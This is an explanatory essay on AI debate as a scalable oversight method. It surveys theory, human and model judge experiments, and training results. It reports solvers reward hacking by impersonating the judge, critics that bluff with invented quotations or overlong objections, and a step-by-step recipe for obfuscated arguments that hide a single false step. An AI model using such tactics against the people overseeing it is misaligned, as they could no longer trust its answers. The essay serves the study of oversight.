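Levy is most dismissive of indirect justification from arguments. He expects well-prepared debaters to outperform genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. A fluent rebuttal shows that the speaker knows the issues and argues well, which may also be true of an industry spokesman.

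Levy compares laypeople who try to settle disputes between experts with experts who stray outside their own field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Someone who studies how viruses evolve usually isn't competent to judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. If people should distrust her confident verdict on lockdowns, Levy says, they should distrust a layperson's even more. Laypeople can only extend the trust they already have, for example from a university to the professors it employs. That works well for people who trust good institutions, but people who trust bad ones end up with false beliefs even though they are just as careful.

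Defenders of debate can answer part of this by pointing out that Levy's spokesman beats the honest scientist because he has had more practice at arguing, whereas two copies of a model have had the same practice. Levy also asks what hope a layperson has when the experts themselves can't agree. That is a good question when experts disagree because the problem is hard, but debaters assigned to opposite sides would keep disagreeing even if both knew the answer.

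Levy also concedes in a footnote that choosing between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch, since the person choosing can build on whatever the experts agree about and let them decide which issues are central. The designers of debate rely on this. They can also set rules that ordinary public disputes lack, such as requiring a debater to answer an objection instead of changing the subject.

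How much less expertise the judge needs depends on whether the dispute narrows to something they can check. Levy also observes that in a dishonest dispute, the dishonest side tries to keep the question hard for outsiders to resolve. A debater that defends a false answer and gains only by winning has the same incentive to do this.

### Finding the step where the debaters differ

Debate addresses this problem by having each debater show the judge the weak steps in the other's argument. If Alice's argument has a weak step, Bob gains by pointing it out. The judge then doesn't have to work out which debater is the better expert.

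Suppose a company has 1,024 receipts and wants to know their total. Alice says it is $48,210 and Bob says $48,300. The judge can read a receipt and add two numbers, but doesn't have time to add up all 1,024. Each debater must give one subtotal for the first 512 receipts and another for the last 512. The judge checks that each debater's subtotals add up to that debater's total, and anyone whose subtotals don't loses immediately. Because the totals differ, the debaters must differ on at least one half. The debate moves to a half on which they differ, and they split it in two again.

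| Splits so far | Receipts in dispute | Alice's figure | Bob's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,024 | $48,210 | $48,300 |
| 1 | 1 to 512 | $23,950 | $24,040 |
| 2 | 257 to 512 | $12,250 | $12,340 |
| 3 | 385 to 512 | $6,110 | $6,200 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 9 | 389 to 390 | $61 | $151 |
| 10 | 389 | $18 | $108 |

After ten splits, only receipt 389 is left. The judge looks at it, sees $18, and rules for Alice. In total, the judge has checked twenty short sums and read one receipt. Doubling the number of receipts would add only one more split, so twenty splits would be enough for a million receipts.

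An honest debater can't lose this game. Suppose Alice always gives the true figures and Bob's total is false. At least one of his two subtotals must also be false, because two true subtotals would add up to the true total. Wherever he and Alice differ, he is wrong. The same holds after every split, so Bob eventually has to make a false claim about a single receipt, though he can choose which one. The judge can therefore settle the dispute without Bob conceding and without deciding who is better at accounting.

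The judge uses the disagreement to decide where to look, so nobody checks what both debaters accept. In this example, both say that receipts 513 to 1,024 add up to $24,260, so the judge never sees those receipts. If both debaters misread a handwritten 7 on receipt 700 as a 1, Alice will win with the wrong total. Two copies of a model are especially likely to misread a receipt in the same way.

Receipt 389 proves only that Bob is wrong. The judge can conclude that Alice is right if one of the two totals must be correct, or if Bob would have challenged any mistake elsewhere in her figures. But if each debater has made a mistake in a different half, they disagree on both halves, and the winner depends on which half the debate moves to. Alice wins if it moves to the half with Bob's mistake, and Bob wins if it moves to the half with hers.

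The game is adapted from one that Irving and colleagues describe for counting the prime numbers below some very large number. In their version, only Alice gives figures. Bob points to a half where he says her count is false, she splits that half again, and they continue until one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. If Alice's original count was true, Bob cannot win. He doesn't need his own count, but he does need to know which half of hers is wrong. If her argument were obfuscated, meaning that it had an error nobody could locate with reasonable effort, he wouldn't know which half to choose.

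The judge must also be able to trust what they see at the end. If Alice could forge receipt 389, the ten splits would lead the judge to a forgery.

### What the 2018 theorem proves

Prime counting is one case of a general theorem in the 2018 paper. Computer scientists usually consider a problem manageable if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the question's length *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. The class of such problems is called P. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program *H*, which reads the question and the debate and picks a winner. They ask which questions *H* can decide with the debaters' help.

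Without help, *H* can decide the problems in P. If one adviser may offer it a solution to check, it can decide the problems in a class called NP. A large sudoku puzzle is a familiar example, since a completed grid is much easier to check than to find. If an opponent may then reply once, *H* can decide any question *q* whose answer is yes exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1.

In words, there is an argument *x* Alice can give such that, for every reply *y* from Bob, the judge rules for her. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula.

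If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between optimal players lets the judge decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include playing perfectly in a version of Go that limits the number of moves, and counting a huge collection of objects when each object is easy to check.

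The proof relies on the textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a formula of this alternating kind. If the formula is true, Alice can always choose statements that let her win, whatever Bob says, and if it is false, Bob can do the same against Alice. The judge needs to read only one line of argument, because both debaters choose their best statement at every turn.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Both debaters must play perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power. Someone must choose a judge that suits the problem, and the judge must apply its rule without error. The question also needs a precise formal definition, which "Is this research project any good?" doesn't have. Nearly all computer scientists believe that PSPACE contains problems outside P, but nobody has proved it. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect practical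 systems to reach all of PSPACE. They take it to show that, in principle, a weak judge needn't limit what debaters can be trained to answer correctly.

Receipts are also unusually easy to debate, because two subtotals determine the total. Much ordinary evidence doesn't combine so neatly. Suppose Alice says a drug works because six small trials each suggest it does. Bob can pick any one of them and truthfully call it weak, even though the six together might make a good case. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point. Bob would then have to show that Alice had overstated her confidence in one of them. They add that people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so the proposal would need testing.

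Chance causes a different problem. In a debate about a simulation that predicts a river's level a year from now by adding random rainfall each day, Alice could make nearly every day wet while keeping each day's rain within the normal range. Repeatedly halving the year would lead the judge to a single day that looked normal, even though the flood she predicted would be extremely unlikely. Bob could sometimes expose her by pointing to a measure, such as the year's total rainfall, whose value would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Irving and colleagues doubt that such a measure always exists, and they leave the general problem open.

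### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Debate with a human judge rests on a conjecture by Irving and colleagues that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They call this their central claim and regard its truth in any particular setting as an empirical question. The rules of the receipts game guarantee that it holds there, but nothing guarantees it in a debate in ordinary language.

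An honest debater should have an advantage, mainly because a liar's story has to fit every fact the opponent might bring up, while the opponent has to find only one that doesn't fit. The 2018 rules increase this advantage because Alice needs to refute only one of Bob's arguments to win. In competitive debate, by contrast, debaters lose marks if they leave any of their opponent's arguments unanswered, so they have a reason to make as many arguments as they can.

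Judges may find that rule unnatural. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate in which Bob makes two points, one of them emotionally powerful, and Alice shows that the other is misleading. The judge should rule against Bob, but may still be thinking about the emotional point.

A refutation can also fail because the judge rejects a premise that both debaters accept. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice starts with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may need several steps to undermine it, and the judge may resist each one. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, or combining the votes of several judges and giving more weight to the better ones. They also suggest finding out which questions people judge badly, so that nobody relies on debates about those.

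Honest debaters have to refute false objections as well as false answers. If Bob invents a flaw in Alice's sound argument, his objection is a lie that she must refute. If he can invent the flaw in one sentence but she needs ten to refute it, she may run out of turns. The conjecture is useful only if an honest debater can refute a lie within the length of the debate.

### Rival advocates in economics

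Economists had already asked when a decision-maker can rely on advisers who want different decisions. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common belief that competition between such advisers brings out all the relevant information. They assumed the information is verifiable, so an adviser can withhold a fact but can't misstate it.

They found that competition may be unnecessary. Suppose a used-car buyer knows that mileage matters and that the seller wants a high price. If the seller doesn't mention the mileage, the buyer should assume that it is very high. So unless the car has the worst possible mileage, the seller does better to reveal it. However, the buyer has to know which facts to ask about and be shrewd enough to treat silence as bad news. If the buyer isn't that shrewd, adding a second seller is not generally enough, because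 both sellers may want to hide the same thing, such as the fact that the buyer would save money by taking the bus.

When the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, competition can reduce or even eliminate the decision-maker's need for prior knowledge and shrewdness, because each adviser wants to reveal any fact the other wants to hide. The designers of debate want something close to this for the judge, and they make the debaters' interests as opposed as possible by rewarding one at the other's expense.

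Debate doesn't automatically meet the other condition, that the information is verifiable. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can rely on well-informed rivals when misreporting would have prohibitive consequences for them, but that in many situations the consequences are tolerable. In a debate, a lie hurts the debater only if the opponent can convince the judge that it is a lie. That is easy with receipt 389 but much harder when the lie is about what a specialist would conclude from a set of data.

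Milgrom and Roberts studied whether advisers reveal information, while Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, asked how to get advisers to look for it. In their model, the decision-maker can't see how hard an investigator works and can base rewards only on the final decision. This makes it hard to motivate one investigator to look for evidence on both sides. If the investigator finds equally strong evidence for and against a change, the two cancel out, and the decision and the reward are the same as if the investigator had done no work. Two investigators, each rewarded when their own side prevails, both have a reason to search.

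Debaters are in a similar position when their reward depends only on the verdict. Partisans may also have advantages when the decision-maker can pay for the information itself. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to such contracts. It finds that partisan advisers are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, and concludes that the decision-maker prefers to have partisans argue against each other.

Partisanship can lead an adviser to withhold evidence, as *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2008) describes for a single adviser. The adviser in its model wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with different beliefs. The more the two disagree, the harder the adviser works to gather evidence, but the less of it the adviser reveals. In the model, the decision-maker still does best to choose an adviser with at least some difference of opinion.

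In a debate, the opponent can supply what the first debater leaves out if it has found the same evidence and would gain by showing it. But neither debater gains by showing that both answers are wrong. If the receipts total $48,150, and the experimenter has assigned Alice $48,210 and Bob $48,300, each has a reason to expose the other's mistake and keep quiet about its own. The judge will pick one of two false totals unless the rules allow a verdict against both.

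## Do judges reach the truth in experiments where the debaters never concede?

When an experimenter assigns the sides, the judge can't learn which answer is true from the fact that the debaters disagree. So if judges are right more often after an assigned debate, they must have learned something from the arguments. To test this, researchers use questions whose answers they already know and compare how often judges are right after a debate with how often they are right with no help, after hearing one adviser, or by tossing a coin.

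### Stories the judge could not read

Most of the early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, usually a short story that the judge couldn't read. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a design in which the story is 5,000 to 8,000 words long. The debaters can show the judge certified quotations from it, so the judge knows that the quoted words are in the story.

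In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns on such stories, but judges became no more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Later experiments had better results. Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after consultancy, but they found no such benefit when GPT-4 debated. Khan and colleagues used more persuasive models as debaters. Their human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people without help, and their model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

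Certified quotations explain much of this. If Alice says the captain lied to his crew and Bob denies it, Alice can quote the lie. Bob can offer an innocent reading of it or quote another line, but he can't make up a line in which the captain tells the truth. Debaters can hide evidence but can't forge it, which is close to what Milgrom and Roberts assumed about rival advisers. The judge also starts out knowing almost nothing, so even one relevant quotation helps a lot.

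The benefit shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* takes this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason about it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that when judges were less capable than the debaters but had the same information, debate was little better than letting the judge answer directly. Debate could even make the judge less accurate when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

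This is a problem for oversight, because a supervisor may have all the data from a research project and still be unable to tell whether the analysis is sound. Giving the supervisor another fact from the data doesn't help much. They need someone to find the faulty step, and they must be able to see that it is faulty.

### Judges who start with an opinion

Most judges already have an opinion on public questions, unlike on a story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. A typical claim is that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

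Two copies of GPT-4o argued over each claim for three rounds, citing references, and the judge could question either of them. The researchers analysed 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The gain over the judges' own first answers was therefore about 7 points, and the lead over consultancy about 10. (Rahman and colleagues also used climate claims, but only with model judges.)

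Consultancy did badly because a single adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. When the adviser truthfully contradicted a judge who had started with the wrong answer, the judge switched to the right one 74.7% of the time. When it falsely contradicted a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge kept that answer only 49.3% of the time. Adding an opponent helped mostly by stopping judges from abandoning right answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates. Debate led consultancy by 15.2 points for this group. Among the sceptics it led by only 4.7 points, which could easily be chance.

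*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a larger group, 507 people who judged questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Participants first said what they believed about a development in general, such as whether anyone has built an aircraft that flies faster than sound, and then chose between two more specific statements. In one pair, about the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market, and the false one was that it had paid for exploratory research and then lost interest.

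Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three turns of at most 100 words, and then the participant chose again. Each participant read only one debate. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false general belief.

Of the 92 people in the basic debate condition, 38 (41.3%) chose the true statement before the debate and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. Among the 80 people who questioned a single adviser, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The table compares the two studies, grouping judges by their initial belief.

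| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Unfamiliar science, true general belief | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Unfamiliar science, false general belief | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |

The improvement among the 92 is unlikely to be due to chance, but their final accuracy isn't clearly better than a coin toss. At the end, 53 of the 92 were right, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 47% to 67%. People who started with false beliefs about the subject improved most, perhaps because they had the most mistakes to correct, but they were still wrong more often than right at the end.

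The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than it looks. The two groups finished 9 points apart, with a rough 95% interval of −6 to +24 points. Their changes from start to finish differed by more, about 19 points, but the debate group started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve. The COVID-19 study is better evidence on whether debate beats a single adviser, although its sessions came from only 68 people.

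After the debate, the researchers also asked another 89 people about a different statement on the same general topic. For example, someone who had read about the supersonic ban might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. This group was right 58.4% of the time, nearly the same as people who answered the question under debate. The researchers think this suggests that what people learn carries over to related questions. It may, but the result would also be this close to 50% if many of these people had learned nothing.

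### Do judges know when they are unsure?

Verdicts that are right 58% or 70% of the time are more useful if the judge can tell which ones are right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome. A judge who is 80% confident scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if right and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if wrong, so lower is better. A judge who knows nothing can score 0.25 by always saying 50%.

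After consultancy, judges scored 0.335, which is worse than if they had said 50% every time. After debate they scored 0.231, which is a real improvement but still poor. Judges were right in 70.1% of debates, so saying 70% every time would have earned them a score of about 0.21. The main problem was overconfidence, especially among judges who said they were more than 80% sure.

The study of unfamiliar science found a similar pattern. After consultancy, in which people heard only one side, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, but accuracy didn't rise. After debate, in which people heard both sides, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and people were right more often than after consultancy.

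Judges were right more often when they were more confident, though. When the researchers pooled people from two debate conditions, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those in which the judge's confidence was at least 75. Only 27.6% of the verdicts had a confidence of at least 85, and 75.0% of these were right. A supervisor who acted only on these verdicts would leave nearly three quarters of the questions undecided and still be wrong on a quarter of the rest.

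A judge can use track records like these to turn "I find Alice more convincing" into a credence. A lay reader of a short debate about unfamiliar science, who knows nothing else about their own reliability, should put about 58% on the side they prefer, or about 74% if they are among the more confident readers. A judge of COVID-19 claims should put about 70% on the side they prefer. These figures differ enough that applying one to a new subject would be risky.

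### Three judges instead of one

Judges who are each only slightly better than chance may do better when their verdicts are combined. In the 507-person study, answers from people who had read the same debate were combined in 72 groups of three. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to more confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The 65.3% is probably better than a coin toss, unlike the 57.6% for single judges.

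Arithmetic accounts for most of the advantage. If three judges are each right 58% of the time and err independently, their majority is right with probability

0.58³ + 3 × 0.58² × 0.42 ≈ 0.62,

which is very close to what the researchers observed. But voting exaggerates whatever the typical judge tends to do. Three judges who are each right only 44% of the time have a majority that is right 41% of the time. In the groups where most members had started with a false general belief, the majority was right 41.7% of the time after the debate. So a jury is a good idea when there is reason to think that most jurors lean towards the truth, and a bad one when most share a misconception.

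Letting the judges talk to each other did not improve their accuracy. In another condition, small groups of people read a debate and then discussed it for three to ten minutes. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. It seems better to collect verdicts separately and count them.

### When the judge is a weaker model

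Training with debate needs far more verdicts than people can give, so the judge will often be a language model weaker than the debaters. The results for such judges are much less consistent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested eight models as judges of the same debates about science. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

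Most of the larger models could already answer the questions correctly, so debate had few errors to fix and could still lead them to abandon a correct answer. To imitate judges with false beliefs, the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. These results are hard to interpret because the prompt told a model to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its view may have been following the first instruction.

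Rahman and colleagues got better results with model judges. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people were, and 78.5% of the time when it played a particular participant and the debaters knew which one. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached 70.7%, 19 points higher than after consultancy. The debaters in this study supplied references, while those in the science study relied on what they knew, so the difference may again depend on whether the debate contained anything new to the judge.

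Juries of models didn't help much either. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were no better than three, as one would expect if copies make the same mistakes. When the researchers made three copies discuss the debate until they agreed, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven copies, minority judges whose general belief was true gave up the right answer 16.5% of the time, while minority judges whose general belief was false adopted it 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in the mixed panels also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of variety mattered.

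### What a critic has to offer

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closest to explaining why debate helps some model judges and not others. It tests five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on 976 programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles. A proposer wrote a solution and defended it, a critic said whether it was right, and the judge, who could see the whole problem, decided. The consultancy version had no critic.

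The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognizes right solutions and how well it recognizes wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Adding the critic raised this score by about 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs, though one of those gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs. Where debate helped, the judge mostly stopped approving wrong solutions. A second adviser who also defended its own solution didn't produce the same gain in the programming pairs where the researchers tried it, so the benefit didn't come just from running the model more often.

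The successful pairs stood out because their critics were better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and their judges checked what the critic said. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from the gpt-oss models, one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those made without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those made with one. With a critic, it summarized the objection instead of testing it. Goldman would say that this judge relied on the critic's testimony and gained no direct justification from the critic's argument.

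Neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairs, so these results don't show which matters more. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal that adds a mathematics setting, describes the dividing line as a threshold of capability that the judge has to reach. With so few pairs, this could be a simpler description of the same finding.

The critic in this design was free to agree with the proposer, so its objection was some evidence against the solution even before the judge read the reasons. In the successful pairs, the judge's score came within 3 points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge had copied the critic's opinion. The reviewers found that these judges did check for themselves, so copying isn't the whole explanation. But in an assigned debate the critic has to object, so the judge can't treat the objection itself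 as evidence, and gains of this size may not carry over.

In 94% to 99% of cases, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals that followed the critic's opening. If that holds more widely, a judge who sees two debaters still disagreeing in the third round has usually learned all they can from the debate by the end of the first.

### Whether belief shows through an assigned side

A debater assigned a side may still do better when it believes that side, as the models did in the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues. If that is generally true, and if models believe true answers more often than false ones, the true side would have an advantage unrelated to how easy it is to refute a lie. The judge would be learning what the debaters believe, even though the experimenter assigned their sides.

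The evidence for this is thin, because the contested questions in that study had no agreed answers for the better-argued side to point to, and its comparison of individual arguments suggested the opposite. Debates also tended to favour whoever spoke second, so the 507-person study had both debaters write each turn at the same time.

That study does hint that a debater's beliefs can affect how it argues. Its debaters' training encouraged them to tell the truth, and the researchers worried that two such debaters would end up saying the same thing in different words. They therefore required each debater to keep to reasoning that fitted its assigned statement. Even with that rule, a model trained this way may argue less forcefully for a false statement. If so, experiments with ordinary chat models make debate look better than it would be with debaters trained only to win.

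### Training debaters on the verdicts

We can only learn what such debaters would do by training them. One early attempt used the hidden-story task with assigned sides and didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first attempt that did.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether debate improves the trained model's own answers. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. One copy wrote a solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged eight times whether the solution's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, a second copy criticized the solution before the judge ruled, and its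 reward was the share of verdicts against the solver. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a judge's mistakes instead of doing the task. By 30% of the way through training, the solver was, about 90% of the time, inserting remarks that impersonated the judge or another participant. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed in line with the truth for much longer. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

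The gain of 2 points is small, but the solver with a critic also stayed near its best for the rest of training. This stability matters more than the gain because, without known answers, nobody can tell when a model has peaked and training should stop.

The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because it earned nothing by conceding. By then, the judge could learn little more from the fact that the critic objected than from the claim of a debater assigned to a side.

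Many of the trained critic's points were useful, such as pointing out a skipped step, but some quibbled about the wording of the problem. In preliminary runs with no length limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of 150 words or fewer fixed this, but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers think this kind of training will normally teach debaters to exploit the judge unless there is some such restriction.

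They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. When the solver could reply to the criticism, the weakened judge stayed more accurate, and the solver did nearly as well as it had with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. A rebuttal helps more against a critic that makes things up. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, where rebuttals added nothing, nobody had trained the critics to win, and they mostly erred by failing to object.

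Debate can apparently improve a model even while its judge gets worse. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment on easier mathematics, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the solver still became more accurate. This can happen because training only needs right solutions to earn more reward than wrong ones, averaged over many debates. Suppose the critic's objections lead the judge to accept only 40% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. The judge now rejects most right solutions, but the solver still doubles its average reward by getting the answer right. Such a judge is much less useful for deciding whether one particular solution is right.

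Mathematics may also make the method look better than it is, since its answers are definite and the judge can often see a mistake. Even so, the critic had trouble convincing the judge of the truth. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers trained it on the correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

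## When does a debate leave the judge with no way to choose?

A debate can stall when it gives the judge nothing definite to check. In the mathematics experiments, the judge could at least look for a skipped step when the critic pointed one out. In other debates, the honest debater may know that the other side is wrong but be unable to find the mistake, the judge may lack the ideas needed to follow the dispute, or people may not agree on any way to check the answer.

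### A mistake nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of the 2018 game with people as both debaters and judges. The questions were physics problems about things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. The first judges, hired online, were often inattentive or reasoned badly, so the researchers began screening candidates. A judge had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them.

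Dishonest debaters tried evading questions and using ambiguous words whose meaning they settled later. The researchers changed the rules to stop these tactics, but they had no fix for long arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which a dishonest debater could often build. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build one for every physics question they had been studying. They called this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but only a few of its many steps are flawed and neither debater knows which.

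Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 independent steps, all of which must hold, and each is 99.9% likely to be true. The chance that they all hold is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the argument probably fails even though every step looks nearly certain. But a judge who checks one step at random will find an error only one time in 1,000.

The judge therefore learns very little from finding no error. Suppose the judge thinks the argument is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one false step among its 1,000. If the judge checks *n* steps at random and finds them all true, then by Bayes' theorem the probability that the argument contains an error is (1 − *n*/1,000)/(2 − *n*/1,000).

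| Steps checked, all of them true | Credence that the argument contains an error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 49.97% |
| 100 | 47.4% |
| 500 | 33.3% |
| 900 | 9.1% |

A judge who has time to check 900 steps hardly needs a debate.

Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help either. Halving worked for the receipts because the honest debater knew the correct subtotals. If Bob knows only that the total is wrong, he has to guess which half to challenge at each of the ten splits, and he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right every time. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise concludes that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random.

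Bob can be sure the conclusion is false without knowing which step is wrong. For example, a fast test can show that a large number isn't prime without finding anything that divides it. If the number is the product of two large random primes, nobody knows a fast way to find them, and a widely used form of encryption depends on this. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how a dishonest debater could exploit such a number. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a divisor. Bob knows from the test that at least one range does, but whichever range he picks, Alice divides it into smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each. To pick correctly every time, Bob would have to find a divisor, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

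Barnes and Christiano give a similar example but doubt it would be a problem in practice. Bob might convince the judge that finding divisors is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof behind his test. The judge could then give little weight to a failure to find a divisor and more to a failure to find a mistake in the proof. Their physics arguments had no such obvious difference.

Obfuscated arguments are also easy to construct. The following method is adapted from Barnes and Christiano's example in formal logic. To support any claim *P*, Alice picks an unrelated claim *B* that neither debater knows to be true or false, and offers two steps:

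1. If *B*, then *P*.
2. If step 1 is true, then *P*.

Together, the steps imply *P*. In formal logic, "if *B*, then *P*" is false only when *B* is true and *P* is false. So if *P* is true, both steps are true. If *P* is false, exactly one step is false. It is step 1 if *B* is true and step 2 if *B* is false. Bob can tell that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Alice can support each step in the same way, with a new unknown claim each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, and if *P* is false, exactly one of them is false.

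In ordinary language, a debater can pick a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim should also sound like something an honest debater would say. A debater who does this many times either ends up defending something true or collects enough false assumptions to support a false answer.

### Why the judge can't just reject long arguments

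Honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments about their physics problems, and each already had about 30 steps. At the points where the judge would have to rule, the widest gap between the debaters' probabilities was about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

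Suppose Alice gives a sound argument of this kind, and Bob says it must contain a mistake but he can't find it. An honest Bob would say the same about an obfuscated argument. If the judge checks some of the steps, all of them will be true if the argument is sound, and almost all will be true if it is obfuscated.

If a judge refused to accept any long argument that one false step would ruin, Bob could defeat a correct proof of 1,000 steps just by insisting that it contained a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept a similar drawback in the newer debate rules they propose, which reject some sound arguments because nothing in the rules separates them from unsound ones.

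Some long arguments still hold despite a few mistakes, and the judge has no reason to reject such arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. Flaws would have to overturn a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, to remove that majority. If that many were flawed, a judge who checked ten favourable studies at random would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one flaw.

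A judge can rely on an argument if it is short enough to search for a single error, or if it would take many errors to make it wrong. Barnes and Christiano agree, but they believe that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind of argument. An expert may have good reason to be 90% confident in something, perhaps because she has seen many similar cases, but be unable to break it into steps that a layperson could check in a reasonable time.

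The finding also limits what we can conclude from the 2018 theorem, which assumes perfect debaters. Barnes and Christiano say that if the debaters must work in polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions with a proof short enough for the debaters to write out in full and for a checker to verify, perhaps using random choices.

One commenter on their report suggested that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. One of the researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step. But an expert may be suspicious only because, in her experience, approaching a problem this way makes it messy. Even if she is right, she may have no way to show this to the judge.

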